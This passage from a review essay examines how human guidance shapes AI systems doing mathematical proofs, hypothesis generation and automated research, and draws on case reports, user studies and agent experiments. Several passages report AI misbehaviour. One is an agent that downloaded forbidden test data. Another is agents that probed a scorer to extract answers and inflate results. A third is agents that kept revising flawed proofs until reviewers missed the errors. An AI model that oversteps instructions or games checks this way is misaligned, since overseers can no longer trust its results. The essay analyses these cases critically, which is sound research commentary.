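The prompt also contains some mathematical knowledge. It names broad approaches to try, such as flows, embeddings and decompositions, and lists errors to look for, such as counting a closed path that repeats an edge as a cycle. The assumption that a proof exists is substantial guidance too. If the agents would otherwise have spent half their time looking for a counterexample, it doubled the effort available for a proof. But OpenAI could not have known in advance that the conjecture was true, and if it had been false, the assumption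 would have set 64 agents to work on an impossible proof.

Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* attributes the result to simply telling the model not to give up. The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the run took just under an hour, far short of the 8-hour minimum, although 64 agents working in parallel can do up to 64 hours of work in that time. The instruction to persist may still have discouraged partial answers, but we can't tell from the published prompt which of its many instructions mattered, or whether any did.

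The Decoder reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations. Readers need to know what a proof borrows to judge how unexpected the rest is. Spencer's *AI solves 50 year old maths problem* also lists a Lean version among OpenAI's documents. The prompt document does not include the number of failed runs. Its instructions are so specific about possible mistakes that they may reflect earlier failures, in which case the hour-long run was only the last part of the work.

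### Steering a project while it runs

Stappers and Lupsasca both had to work through an ordinary session with a model, whereas *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system designed for the user to steer. The user first discusses the problem with a project coordinator agent and approves a research question and a list of goals. The coordinator then starts parallel "workstreams", each with an agent that can call on others to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. A workstream counts as complete only after reviewer agents approve its report, and the system keeps a record of failed workstreams.

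The user can message the project coordinator at any time, and the coordinator can ask for help. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the moving-sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get around corners in a corridor. When a search for an upper bound becomes too slow, the coordinator asks whether the user has any intuition about how to rule out more cases. The user suggests a criterion from topology and requests more workstreams while the current one continues.

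The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. The question was whether every finite group has a "just finite" presentation. A presentation describes a group by generators and relations, which are equations that the generators must satisfy. A presentation of a finite group is just finite if removing any one of its relations makes the group infinite. For example, one generator a with the relation a⁵ = 1 gives a group of five elements, and without the relation the group is infinite.

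Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system started one workstream to prove the statement and another to disprove it. The successful workstream began with a computer search for presentations that are not "just finite". It found two, but these didn't settle the question, since a group can have many presentations. A reviewer agent then noticed a method that could prove the statement instead, and the workstream changed course. A reviewer found a gap in the resulting proof, so the system marked it as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway, saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and realised that he could fill the gap.

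After Lackenby explained the correction, the system wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. He generalised the result, added examples and sent the paper back for a last review, which found two minor issues.

The unexpected idea therefore came from the agents, while Lackenby supplied a step of the proof and recognised that a rejected draft was worth repairing. Under Dahal and colleagues' definition, the run was coverage-bound until he stepped in, because it contained no correct proof to choose. A system that showed its user only approved results would have hidden the idea from him. The successful workstream had also started by searching for examples suggesting that the statement was false. An instruction to assume that the statement was true, like the one in OpenAI's prompt, might have prevented that search.

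Gergely Bérczi gave more guidance at the start. He was studying conjectures that certain sequences of coefficients are positive and log-concave, meaning that the square of each term is at least the product of its two neighbours (as in 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, where 4² is more than 1 × 6). He wrote a short note with the background, known methods and a possible direction from his earlier work with AlphaEvolve, another Google system. The AI co-mathematician found that one conjecture failed for n = 1 and n = 2, adjusted it, and produced proofs of two conjectures. People were still reviewing these proofs in detail when Zheng and colleagues reported the case.

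Semon Rezchikov supplied papers and worked with the coordinator to precisely state a technical question from his research on Hamiltonian systems. The system produced a key lemma that held up under careful checking and essentially answered the question. It also helped by quickly reaching a dead end on another approach, which Rezchikov said might otherwise have taken him a week.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found the system less effective, but they don't say how many. The paper thanks nearly 40 people for testing it and describes three successes. It also describes typical failures. An agent that can't repair an argument may keep revising it until the reviewers miss the error. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agree, and the revisions become increasingly detached from reality. Early users learned to recognise these loops and to trust their output less.

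These failures qualify the advice to keep an agent going, because more rounds can either improve a proof or make its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's instruction to return only a proof that survives hostile checking could have either effect, so a check from outside the loop is important.

The AI co-mathematician achieved its best-known score without human guidance. In May 2026 it set a record of 48% on the original Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, though later systems have overtaken it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which gives a contributor's account of the benchmark, describes Tier 4 problems as ones that a professional mathematician would work on or pass to an advanced postdoc. The system solved 23 of 48 problems in a special mode that accepted no human input after the question. It had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on model calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the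 model it runs on, scored 19%, also without human guidance, but Epoch AI normally imposes a token limit. The improvement therefore reflects both better organisation and more computation.

### Choosing hypotheses for the laboratory

A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but a hypothesis in biology needs an experiment, so deciding what to test is a major part of guiding the model. Google DeepMind (2026) presented its work on Co-Scientist, a multi-agent system for generating hypotheses, in *Nature* in May. The scientist defines the research challenge. According to Google's *Gemini for Science*, agents then generate, debate and evaluate hypotheses in an "idea tournament". *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026) describes an early phase in which agents explore a wide range of ideas and a later one in which an agent acts as a peer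 reviewer. The system also revises its hypotheses as it works.

One project used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to Google Cloud's slide deck *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026), Co-Scientist wrote proposals in the style of applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and expert oncologists reviewed them and selected some for testing. Experiments on cells then supported the predictions. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* adds that the drugs selectively killed cells at concentrations realistic in patients. This is only early evidence of effectiveness, because many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in people.

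The oncologists' selection may account for much of the success. Suppose, for illustration, that the system proposes 30 drugs, of which 3 work, and that the laboratory can test 5. Five drugs chosen at random would include at least one that works 43% of the time. If experts first narrowed the same list to 10 without losing any of the 3, that chance would rise to 92%. To separate the system's contribution from the oncologists', a laboratory would have to test some randomly chosen proposals alongside the oncologists' picks.

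Experts choosing among hypotheses may also use information that the published literature lacks. A hypothesis can look new only because the people who tried it never published their failure. A specialist who has heard about the failure can reject the hypothesis at once, while a panel of agents that relies on published papers may rank it highly. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade publication, reports that the next priorities for development include better access to negative results and better fact-checking.

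Scripps AI Enablement lists two further tests. Co-Scientist proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, and experiments on organoids, small laboratory-grown models of human liver tissue, supported them. The system also arrived at a mechanism for the transfer of genes linked to antibiotic resistance between bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College had already discovered this mechanism but not yet published it. As with Lupsasca's symmetries, the unpublished finding is a strong check on the answer, but it is a weaker test of discovery if people who know the answer also frame the question, because what they choose to mention can point towards it.

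Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) describes a newer project in which Filippo Menolascina used the system to look for drug combinations and to investigate why the approved drug resmetirom helps only some patients. In this project, the answer was not available in advance. According to a Nature Asia press release, a scientist is always meant to stay in the loop. It is therefore natural to evaluate the system and its user together.

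### Success rates and the need for guidance

A single success, if the checks are sound, proves that a guided model can produce an unexpected idea that works. A case report can also show in detail how the idea came about. We know, for instance, which earlier result led Claude to its rule and what was wrong with the proof that Lackenby repaired. These details suggest techniques that others can test, such as keeping written logs, starting with warm-up problems and not telling most agents the favoured approach.

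Readers can't infer success rates from success stories alone, because they don't see the failures. Willison (2026) made this point about a later set of ten mathematical results from OpenAI, each reportedly produced for less than $2,000. OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. If one attempt in ten succeeds and every attempt costs $2,000, the average cost per result is $20,000, including the failed attempts.

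OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) is more informative because it covers attempts at all ten problems in a set. OpenAI believed that at least five of its proofs were likely to be correct, and several others were still under review. It had also thought its solution to problem 2 was probably right, but withdrew that claim after reading the official commentary and other people's analyses. The report gives a rough success rate, and the withdrawal shows that early announcements can be wrong. But OpenAI's staff interacted with the models by hand, and there was no matching set of attempts without them, so the rate is weak evidence of what their guidance added.

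Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that a model settled the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem about 80 years old, in response to a straightforward query. So when a model solves a famous problem after a long prompt, that alone doesn't establish that the prompt was responsible. The elaborate prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture may still have been necessary, since the problems are different.

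If 500 researchers each guide a model on an open problem, and an unguided attempt at the same cost would succeed 2% of the time, about ten will succeed even if their guidance has no effect. All ten can publish an account of the prompts that came before the breakthrough. If guidance doubles the success rate, there will be about 20 such accounts. Each account would look much the same in either case, so readers would need the total number of attempts and a best-of-n baseline to know whether guidance helped. Rezchikov found that other AI systems failed on the same prompt he had used, but Zheng and colleagues note that such a comparison means little without repeated attempts under controlled conditions.

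Lackenby's case is probably the best evidence among the five that a person's help was necessary, because the system had stopped with a proof it had marked as wrong and he supplied the missing step. But the agents might have filled the gap on another attempt. One could test this by giving the system the flawed draft and the reviewer's criticism several times, without Lackenby's correction, and counting how often it repaired the proof.

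## User studies of researchers steering idea-generating tools

User studies recruit participants before anyone knows how well they will do and report all the results, so they include the failures that case reports leave out. But participants usually have only an hour or two with a tool, and they produce questions or proposals that nobody has tested.

### Ideas before and after anyone tried them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known study of AI research ideas. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its results no longer measure what models can do, but its design is still useful because it tested one simple form of human guidance. The study recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP): 49 wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing their source (24 did both). All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language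 models, on seven topics such as coding, safety and mathematics. Writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average.

An agent produced the AI ideas by retrieving papers and generating 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were not near-duplicates. It then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs over five rounds. Reviewers saw 49 of the agent's top-ranked ideas and 49 that the first author, Chenglei Si, had picked by hand from its output. A language model rewrote every idea, human or AI, in the same style.

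| Mean score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas reranked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas for novelty. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. The human writers could also have done better, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

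Having a person, Si, rerank the ideas raised the overall score by 0.49 points, but novelty by only 0.16 and feasibility by only 0.11. Si and the agent each selected 49 ideas, 17 of which were the same. If those 17 had the same scores in both sets, as the number of reviews suggests, Si's other 32 must have scored about 0.49 × 49/32 ≈ 0.75 points higher on average than the ideas they replaced. That is a substantial gain from guidance that adds no ideas, and extra sampling can't explain it because both selections came from the same pool. However, only one person did the reranking, and the main tests compared each AI set with the human ideas, not with the other AI set.

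It is also unclear what the overall score measures. It correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an expert who picks exciting ideas could raise the overall score even if none of them worked. Reviewers didn't agree much either. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with them 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 72% for papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference.

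In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had the ideas carried out. They randomly assigned 19 human and 24 AI ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

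| Mean score (1 to 10) | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, so their early lead was misleading. It is less certain that the human ideas were better, because the final differences are not significant when each idea counts once. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the differences significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

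Part of the explanation is that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work. Some also liked plans that were impractical to carry out. One AI proposal, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", earned praise for planning to have native speakers of several languages judge the output. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost their planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

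This also casts doubt on the value of reranking. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09. With only 24 ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so an expert's choice might still help a little, but there is no sign that the ideas rated highest beforehand worked best. The follow-up's main comparison divides the ideas only into human and AI groups, so we don't know whether Si's picks held up better than the agent's.

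### Steering while the tool generates ideas

A person who reranks finished ideas can choose better ones but can't widen the range of ideas. Several tools let researchers intervene earlier, when they can still change which ideas the tool generates.

*CoQuest* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of sharing control between a researcher and a GPT-3.5 agent. The researcher enters a rough idea, and the agent searches papers on human-computer interaction (HCI) and proposes three research questions. In the breadth-first design, the questions are alternatives, and the researcher chooses which to develop and can comment before the next round. In the depth-first design, the agent derives the second question from the first and the third from the second, without input from the researcher in between.

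Twenty HCI researchers, all current or recent graduate students, used both designs in sessions of one to two hours. They developed questions on virtual and augmented reality in education with one design and on AI and crowdsourcing with the other. They reported feeling more creative with the breadth-first design (3.78 out of 5, against 3.18) and trusting it more (4.15 against 3.50). Twelve of the 20 preferred it. In interviews, participants said choosing among three options gave them more control.

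Yet during the tasks, the same participants had rated the depth-first questions as more novel (3.78 against 3.28) and more surprising. When the agent ran for two steps without input, it added concepts that participants had not asked for. One participant entered "crowdsourcing and AI" and was confused when medical diagnosis appeared in the second question and disappeared in the third. More participants, however, described such additions as insightful or impressive.

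This suggests that less control can lead to more unexpected questions, but there is another explanation. Each depth-first question refines the one before, and questions further down a chain tended to get higher novelty ratings in general (a correlation of 0.41), although ratings seemed to drop from about the ninth step. The extra refinement may therefore matter more than the researcher's absence. A third design, in which the researcher comments after each of the three steps, could separate the two. Participants who wrote longer comments to the agent also tended to give higher ratings for novelty, value, surprise and relevance, which hardly suggests that researchers should stay out of the way. (They may simply have been more enthusiastic.)

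*Scideator* (Radensky, Siangliulue and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers steer with facets, three short phrases that describe a paper's purpose, its mechanism and the evaluation that tests whether the mechanism works. The researcher supplies a few papers, and the system looks for others with an analogous purpose and mechanism. It finds four papers at each of four distances, from very similar papers to papers in a different area of computer science.

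Scideator can combine the purpose of a researcher's paper with the mechanism of a nearby paper, or the reverse. For example, the researcher's paper might help people develop research questions by having them work with a language model, while a nearby paper helps writers develop hypotheses for crime stories using discussion agents that ask structured questions. Combining the first paper's purpose with the second's mechanism gives a tool in which discussion agents help scientists find research questions. The researcher can select both a purpose and a mechanism, or select only a purpose and let the system find mechanisms for it. Selecting from a list is similar to naming a rare approach in a hint, except that the researcher can recognise a promising purpose or mechanism without having thought of it.

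The system then compares the idea with the ten most relevant papers it can find and labels it "novel" or "not novel". If it labels the idea "not novel", it suggests replacing one facet. The standard is fairly low, since an idea can pass by differing from the retrieved papers in a single core facet, so a pointless combination could easily pass.

In the 2026 version of the study, 22 computer scientists used Scideator and a simpler tool running on the same language model. They said Scideator supported their creativity significantly more, especially in exploring different ideas. When they described new concepts they had found, they usually credited Scideator's facets or ideas, whereas with the simpler tool they most often credited the papers they had brought. So the facets probably broadened what participants considered. But Scideator also searches for papers, drafts several analogies and criticises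 its own ideas before showing them, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Participants also tended to judge an idea less novel when the system labelled it "not novel".

In both tools the researcher decides where to go next. *IRIS* (Garikaparthi et al., 2025) can also search by itself, using Monte Carlo tree search as AutoDiscovery does. Each node holds a draft research brief, and the system can move to a new node by generating an idea or by refining one using retrieved papers, an automated review, or the user's feedback. A language model acting as reviewer scores each brief, and the search uses these scores as its reward.

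The search chooses among branches with a standard formula:

priority = average reward + c √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the parent node, n is the number of visits to the branch itself, and c sets how much the search favours neglected branches. Take c = 0.5 and a parent with 22 visits. A branch with an average reward of 0.8 after 20 visits has a priority of about 1.00, and one with an average of 0.6 after only 2 visits has about 1.22, so the search tries the second. As visits accumulate, the average reward matters more.

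The user's feedback produces a new draft, but the automated reviewer's scores influence whether the search keeps working on it. If the reviewer undervalues an unusual idea, the search may drift away from the direction the user asked for. This is plausible because the best language-model judge that Si and colleagues tested in 2024 agreed with expert verdicts on ideas only 53% of the time. Newer judges may do better, but a user who cares about an unusual branch would be wise to return to it rather than rely on its score.

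### Varying the researcher's control

These tools differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much control is best. In *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) built one system and varied how much control the researcher had. Three agents help to write a research proposal: an Ideator suggests initial ideas, a Writer turns one into a full draft, and an Evaluator criticises the draft. The Ideator and Writer ran on GPT-4.1 and the Evaluator on Claude Sonnet 3.7, to avoid a model favouring its own writing. At every level of control, the researcher supplied keywords and could choose and modify an initial idea, but the levels differed in what happened next.

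| Stage | Low control | Medium control | Intensive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | agents choose the papers | researcher searches and selects | as for medium |
| Drafting | agents write and revise | researcher can request changes to a section | researcher can also edit the text and mark passages for revision |
| Critique | agents criticise the draft and choose improvements | researcher sets the criteria and picks from suggested improvements | researcher can also answer the critique and rewrite the suggestions |

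The 54 participants, 40 of them PhD students, came from fields ranging from chemistry to education. Each was randomly assigned to one level, spent 35 to 40 minutes on a proposal in their own field, and then completed a survey and an interview. Removing three outliers left 17 people at each level. Participants rated how well the system supported their creativity, with extra weight on the aspects they considered important, and how much effort the task took.

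| Mean score (0 to 100) | Low | Medium | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity support | 59.7 | 53.1 | 63.2 |
| Effort | 50.4 | 52.6 | 51.6 |

More control didn't steadily increase creativity support, and it hardly changed the effort. Although none of the differences is significant (p = 0.35 for creativity support and 0.88 for effort), Liu, Choi and colleagues plausibly suggest that medium control gave people enough options to burden them but too few to make them feel in charge. They calculate that the study would have needed 160 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit or drawback of control.

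They also found that people who reported more effort tended to report less creativity support, with correlations of −0.56 at the low level, −0.57 at the medium level and −0.21 at the intensive level. They interpret the weaker correlation at the intensive level as a better balance, in which effort feels more worthwhile. But with 17 people per group, a gap as large as that between −0.57 and −0.21 would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Among the subscores, exploration rose with some kinds of effort at the low level, and collaboration and expressiveness rose with perceived difficulty at the intensive level. With so many possible pairings, these patterns are best treated as suggestions for another study.

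The groups differed more clearly in their logged behavior. People with low control asked for a whole new proposal about 12 times an hour, roughly twice as often as the others, since this was their main way of changing anything. People with medium control requested changes to single sections 11 times an hour, compared with 7 for those with intensive control. People with intensive control often responded to the Evaluator's critiques but seldom used the option to rewrite its suggested improvements, doing so less than once an hour.

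In the interviews, participants at all levels said their work had shifted from producing ideas to checking them. They had to verify citations and judge methods without having followed the reasoning behind them. A PhD student whose draft proposed social network analysis couldn't tell whether the method suited the question. Finer control helped some participants with this and frustrated others. One asked for the length of a biological material and got a range that matched their supervisor's advice. Another asked for more detail on one sentence and lost important information when the system replaced the whole paragraph.

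Participants disagreed about the quality of the ideas. Some were glad to have a scattered thought quickly turned into a structured draft. Others, including people with intensive control, called the results repetitive or doubted they were feasible. A PhD student with low control said a promising idea could be "a completely different story once you start working in the lab."

Participants also said whose work the proposal was. Of the 51, 27 called it co-created, 16 called it the AI's work and 8 called it their own. Each participant then divided the contribution between themselves and the AI. Those who called the proposal the AI's work gave the AI the larger share at every level of control. The paper reports the split for 25 of the 27 participants who called the proposal co-created. Of these, 11 gave themselves the larger share, 8 gave it to the AI and 6 divided it equally. The groups were too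 small for a significance test, but control doesn't seem to have had a strong effect.

People's sense of ownership depended more on whether they valued the original idea or the work of developing it. Two PhD students with intensive control both said the main idea was theirs. One claimed 70% of the contribution because the AI had only polished the idea, while the other credited the AI with 80% because it had supplied all the technical details. A feeling of ownership is therefore a poor measure of how much a person's guidance changed the outcome.

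### Why so few studies test the ideas

User studies are good at measuring how people experience a tool. Novelty ratings, feelings of control and reports of effort are easy to collect, and they matter because researchers won't keep using a tool that they distrust or find exhausting. But in CoQuest and the ownership study, the people who steered the tool also judged the results. Someone who has spent half an hour improving a proposal may overrate it, or may be tired of it. Blind reviewers avoid this problem, but they can be wrong about what will work, as shown by the drop in AI ideas' scores after the ideas were executed.

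None of the comparisons of interactive tools described here includes an autonomous run at the same cost. The low-control group comes closest, but its participants still chose an initial idea and kept asking for new drafts. The studies therefore show which form of steering people preferred, but not how much steering improved the results.

Cost is a large part of the reason. Suppose that researchers want to know whether intensive control leads to better executed ideas than low control, and that a difference of half a point on a 10-point scale would matter. If scores vary between ideas with a standard deviation of about 1.25, as the overall scores did in the 2024 study, a standard rule of thumb gives

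16 × (1.25/0.5)² = 100 ideas per group

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 103 hours per idea, carrying out 200 ideas would take more than 20,000 hours. At the rates that Si and colleagues paid ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus), it would cost about $530,000 before computing and reviews. The comparison becomes much cheaper when agents can carry out the ideas themselves and a program can score the results.

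## Research agents with and without human guidance

Few researchers have compared guided and unguided runs of agents that carry out their own ideas. The closest studies either run the same system with and without a scientist's choices, or give some agents a starting direction and let others find their own.

### Steering DiscoveryAgent between rounds

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works in rounds, each devoted to one hypothesis. A "director" agent decides which analyses would test the hypothesis and requests them one at a time from other agents, which write code or search the web. A round usually allows up to 10 requests. The system then merges the results into a written memory that carries over to the next round.

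Between rounds, a hypothesis-generation agent reads the memory and the latest report and proposes several hypotheses, each with a justification and a test plan. The scientist can accept one, edit it, send it back with comments or write a different one. The scientist can also add general guidance, such as an instruction to avoid causal language. In autonomous mode, the agent proposes a single hypothesis and the director tests it without anyone's approval.

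Before choosing the next hypothesis, the scientist can question an audit agent, which can read every saved step of the research but can't alter it. For example, it can find the analysis behind a claim or explain how the code handled a dataset. Queen and colleagues tested it by inserting 36 errors into an AI-written paper and giving eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find them. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 of the errors on average. The other four, who had only the paper and the code and weren't allowed to use AI tools, found 0.25. The difference is large even for such small groups, but an ordinary coding agent might have provided some of the same help. Even with an audit agent, the researchers missed about 90% of the errors, so a scientist who consults one can still choose the next hypothesis based on a faulty result.

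Queen and colleagues used DiscoveryAgent on five tasks, but ran both modes on only one of them.

| Task | Autonomous run | Steered run |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying variable stars | 86.2% balanced accuracy | none |
| Predicting the effects of protein mutations | median correlation 0.531 | median correlation 0.551 |
| Estimating distances to galaxies | none | a model combining images and brightness |
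| Exploring US survey data | none | a rising insurance burden in Florida |
| Linking gene networks to disease | none | a class of "relay genes" |

In the protein task, the agents had to predict how swapping one amino acid for another changes what a protein does. The data came from ProteinGym, a collection of 217 sets of laboratory measurements. The score is a Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of the mutations with the measured one and equals 1 for a perfect match. The steered run's predictor did better than the autonomous run's on 134 of the 217 sets, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0006). The two predictors ranked second and third out of 113 methods.

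The significance test shows that one finished predictor is better than another across many proteins. There was only one run of each kind, so the test can't show that steering would win again. The runs also used different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and executed the code for the first eight rounds of the steered run, while the autonomous run used Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. When Queen and colleagues gave the same task to a plain coding agent, it scored 0.530 with Opus and 0.505 with Sonnet. That difference of 0.025 isn't significant, but it is larger than the difference of 0.020 between the steered and autonomous runs. The steered run also had a higher limit on requests in its last round and an extra step for combining its results. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit steering alone because of these differences.

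The scientist may still have made the result more effective. Drawing on experience in protein modelling, he or she steered the agents towards learning the effects of mutations directly from the measurements, while the autonomous run combined scores from existing models. But this direction was hardly unexpected, since Kermut, an existing predictor and the only method that beat the steered run, also learns from measured effects.

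The autonomous run needed a different kind of human help. It had downloaded the test data despite an instruction not to, and an audit agent traced the download to a particular round. Queen and colleagues restored the state saved after round 5, blocked access to the data and resumed the run.

### Three open-ended investigations

Queen and colleagues did not run an autonomous version of the other three steered tasks, so these are closer to the case reports of guided successes than to a comparison, but they show what scientists used their control for.

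An astrophysicist guided DiscoveryAgent through 16 rounds of work on using images and brightness measurements to estimate the distances of galaxies. Early on, the astrophysicist repeatedly had to restate the goal, particularly whether the system should pick out nearby galaxies or predict every galaxy's distance. DiscoveryAgent introduced the successful design in round 9 and trained 190 model configurations in all. Its best model ranked a nearby galaxy above a more distant one 97.1% of the time, compared with 95.1% for an earlier classifier. Although effective, the design was not especially surprising, because it resembles earlier models that combine images with catalogue data.

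The economics task began with a broad request for interesting patterns in US survey data. Over several rounds, an economist narrowed it to home insurance in Florida, where the median annual premium rose from $1,400 in 2018 to $2,200 in 2023. Insurance spending rose from 4.9% to 6.6% of income for the poorest quarter of homeowners, and from 1.0% to 1.2% for the richest quarter. The economist's main complaint was that the agents kept trying to draw causal conclusions from descriptive data, so much of the guidance went into preventing unsupported claims.

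The genetics task came closest to producing an unexpected idea. A computational biologist asked how genes linked to autoimmune disease behave when researchers switch them off in immune cells. After several hypotheses failed, DiscoveryAgent proposed in round 5 that disease genes are often "relay genes", which many genes regulate and which influence many others. A later reanalysis found that the odds of a link to autoimmune disease were 2.44 times as high for relay genes as for other genes.

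Queen and colleagues also had a coding agent running on Opus 4.6 explore the same data and write 100 hypotheses. Only one combined incoming and outgoing connections, and it made a different prediction, which the data did not support. This rough best-of-100 baseline for unexpectedness suggests that the relay-gene idea was rare. But the coding agent didn't have the results of DiscoveryAgent's earlier rounds, which had ruled out simpler explanations. An autonomous DiscoveryAgent with those results might have proposed relay genes too. The biologist's contribution is also hard to isolate, because the system's draft hypotheses often needed substantial editing.

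The biologist compared the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student. In round 3, for instance, the system grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which made the round's conclusion unreliable. An audit agent found the mistake only after the run, so the biologist chose later hypotheses without knowing about it.

### Different starting directions for parallel agents

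A much lighter form of guidance is to tell each agent roughly where to start. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried this on the question of how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

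(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% with the method and 80% when trained on correct answers, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on this measure.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, sharing their findings and code. Each received a different, deliberately vague direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one was told to use tools for examining a model's internals, and another to think about reweighting the training data. The team reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. A second team of nine agents without assigned directions improved more slowly and reached a little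 under 0.69, almost three times the human score.

The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Wen and colleagues tracked this by sorting ideas into 11 families and calculating the Shannon entropy of the mix, which is higher when agents spread out more evenly:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents in nine different families have an entropy of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. If six of them move to self-training and the other three stay in separate families, it falls to about 1.45 bits. The assigned directions largely prevented such a collapse.

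The metaphor tests by Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that vague encouragement does little to widen a model's range of ideas. The directions here were also vague, but they probably worked because they differed from agent to agent. A person can spread agents out this way without knowing which direction is best. Some agents succeeded in directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, and that a stricter guide might have ruled out.

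However, there was only one team of each kind. Because the agents shared what they found, one lucky discovery could have raised a whole team's results, so the comparison has far fewer than nine independent results on each side. The final scores are also too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score each time, which let them tune their methods to the test. Some worked out individual correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score, although Anthropic reports that the researchers disqualified the hacks they detected. On new datasets, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. It brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

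More detailed guidance seemed to make the agents perform worse. In early development runs, Wen and colleagues prescribed a sequence of steps, from proposing an idea through planning and coding to a full experiment. Agents without a prescribed sequence did better because they could run a small test of an uncertain assumption before running a full experiment. Giving the agents a pool of specific ideas written in advance by Claude also led to much worse results. The pool focused heavily on self-training, and many of its ideas sounded good but didn't work. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these tests at full scale, so the findings are preliminary.

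In *EurekAgent*, Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) also argue against prescribing how agents should work. Their system fixes the budget, hides the scoring program and lets people intervene, but leaves research strategy to the agents. Agents working in the same round can't see each other's solutions, which should slow convergence without anyone assigning directions. The system set a record for packing 26 circles into a square for less than $11 in model calls, but it beat the previous best AI result by only about 0.000013 on a score of 2.636. A good result from a system with little guidance also doesn't show that a more guided one would have done worse.

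### Starting from a researcher's idea

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a more specific kind of seed in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks per behaviour but not the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them.

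Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of its improvements across the benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 10% on another, its geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

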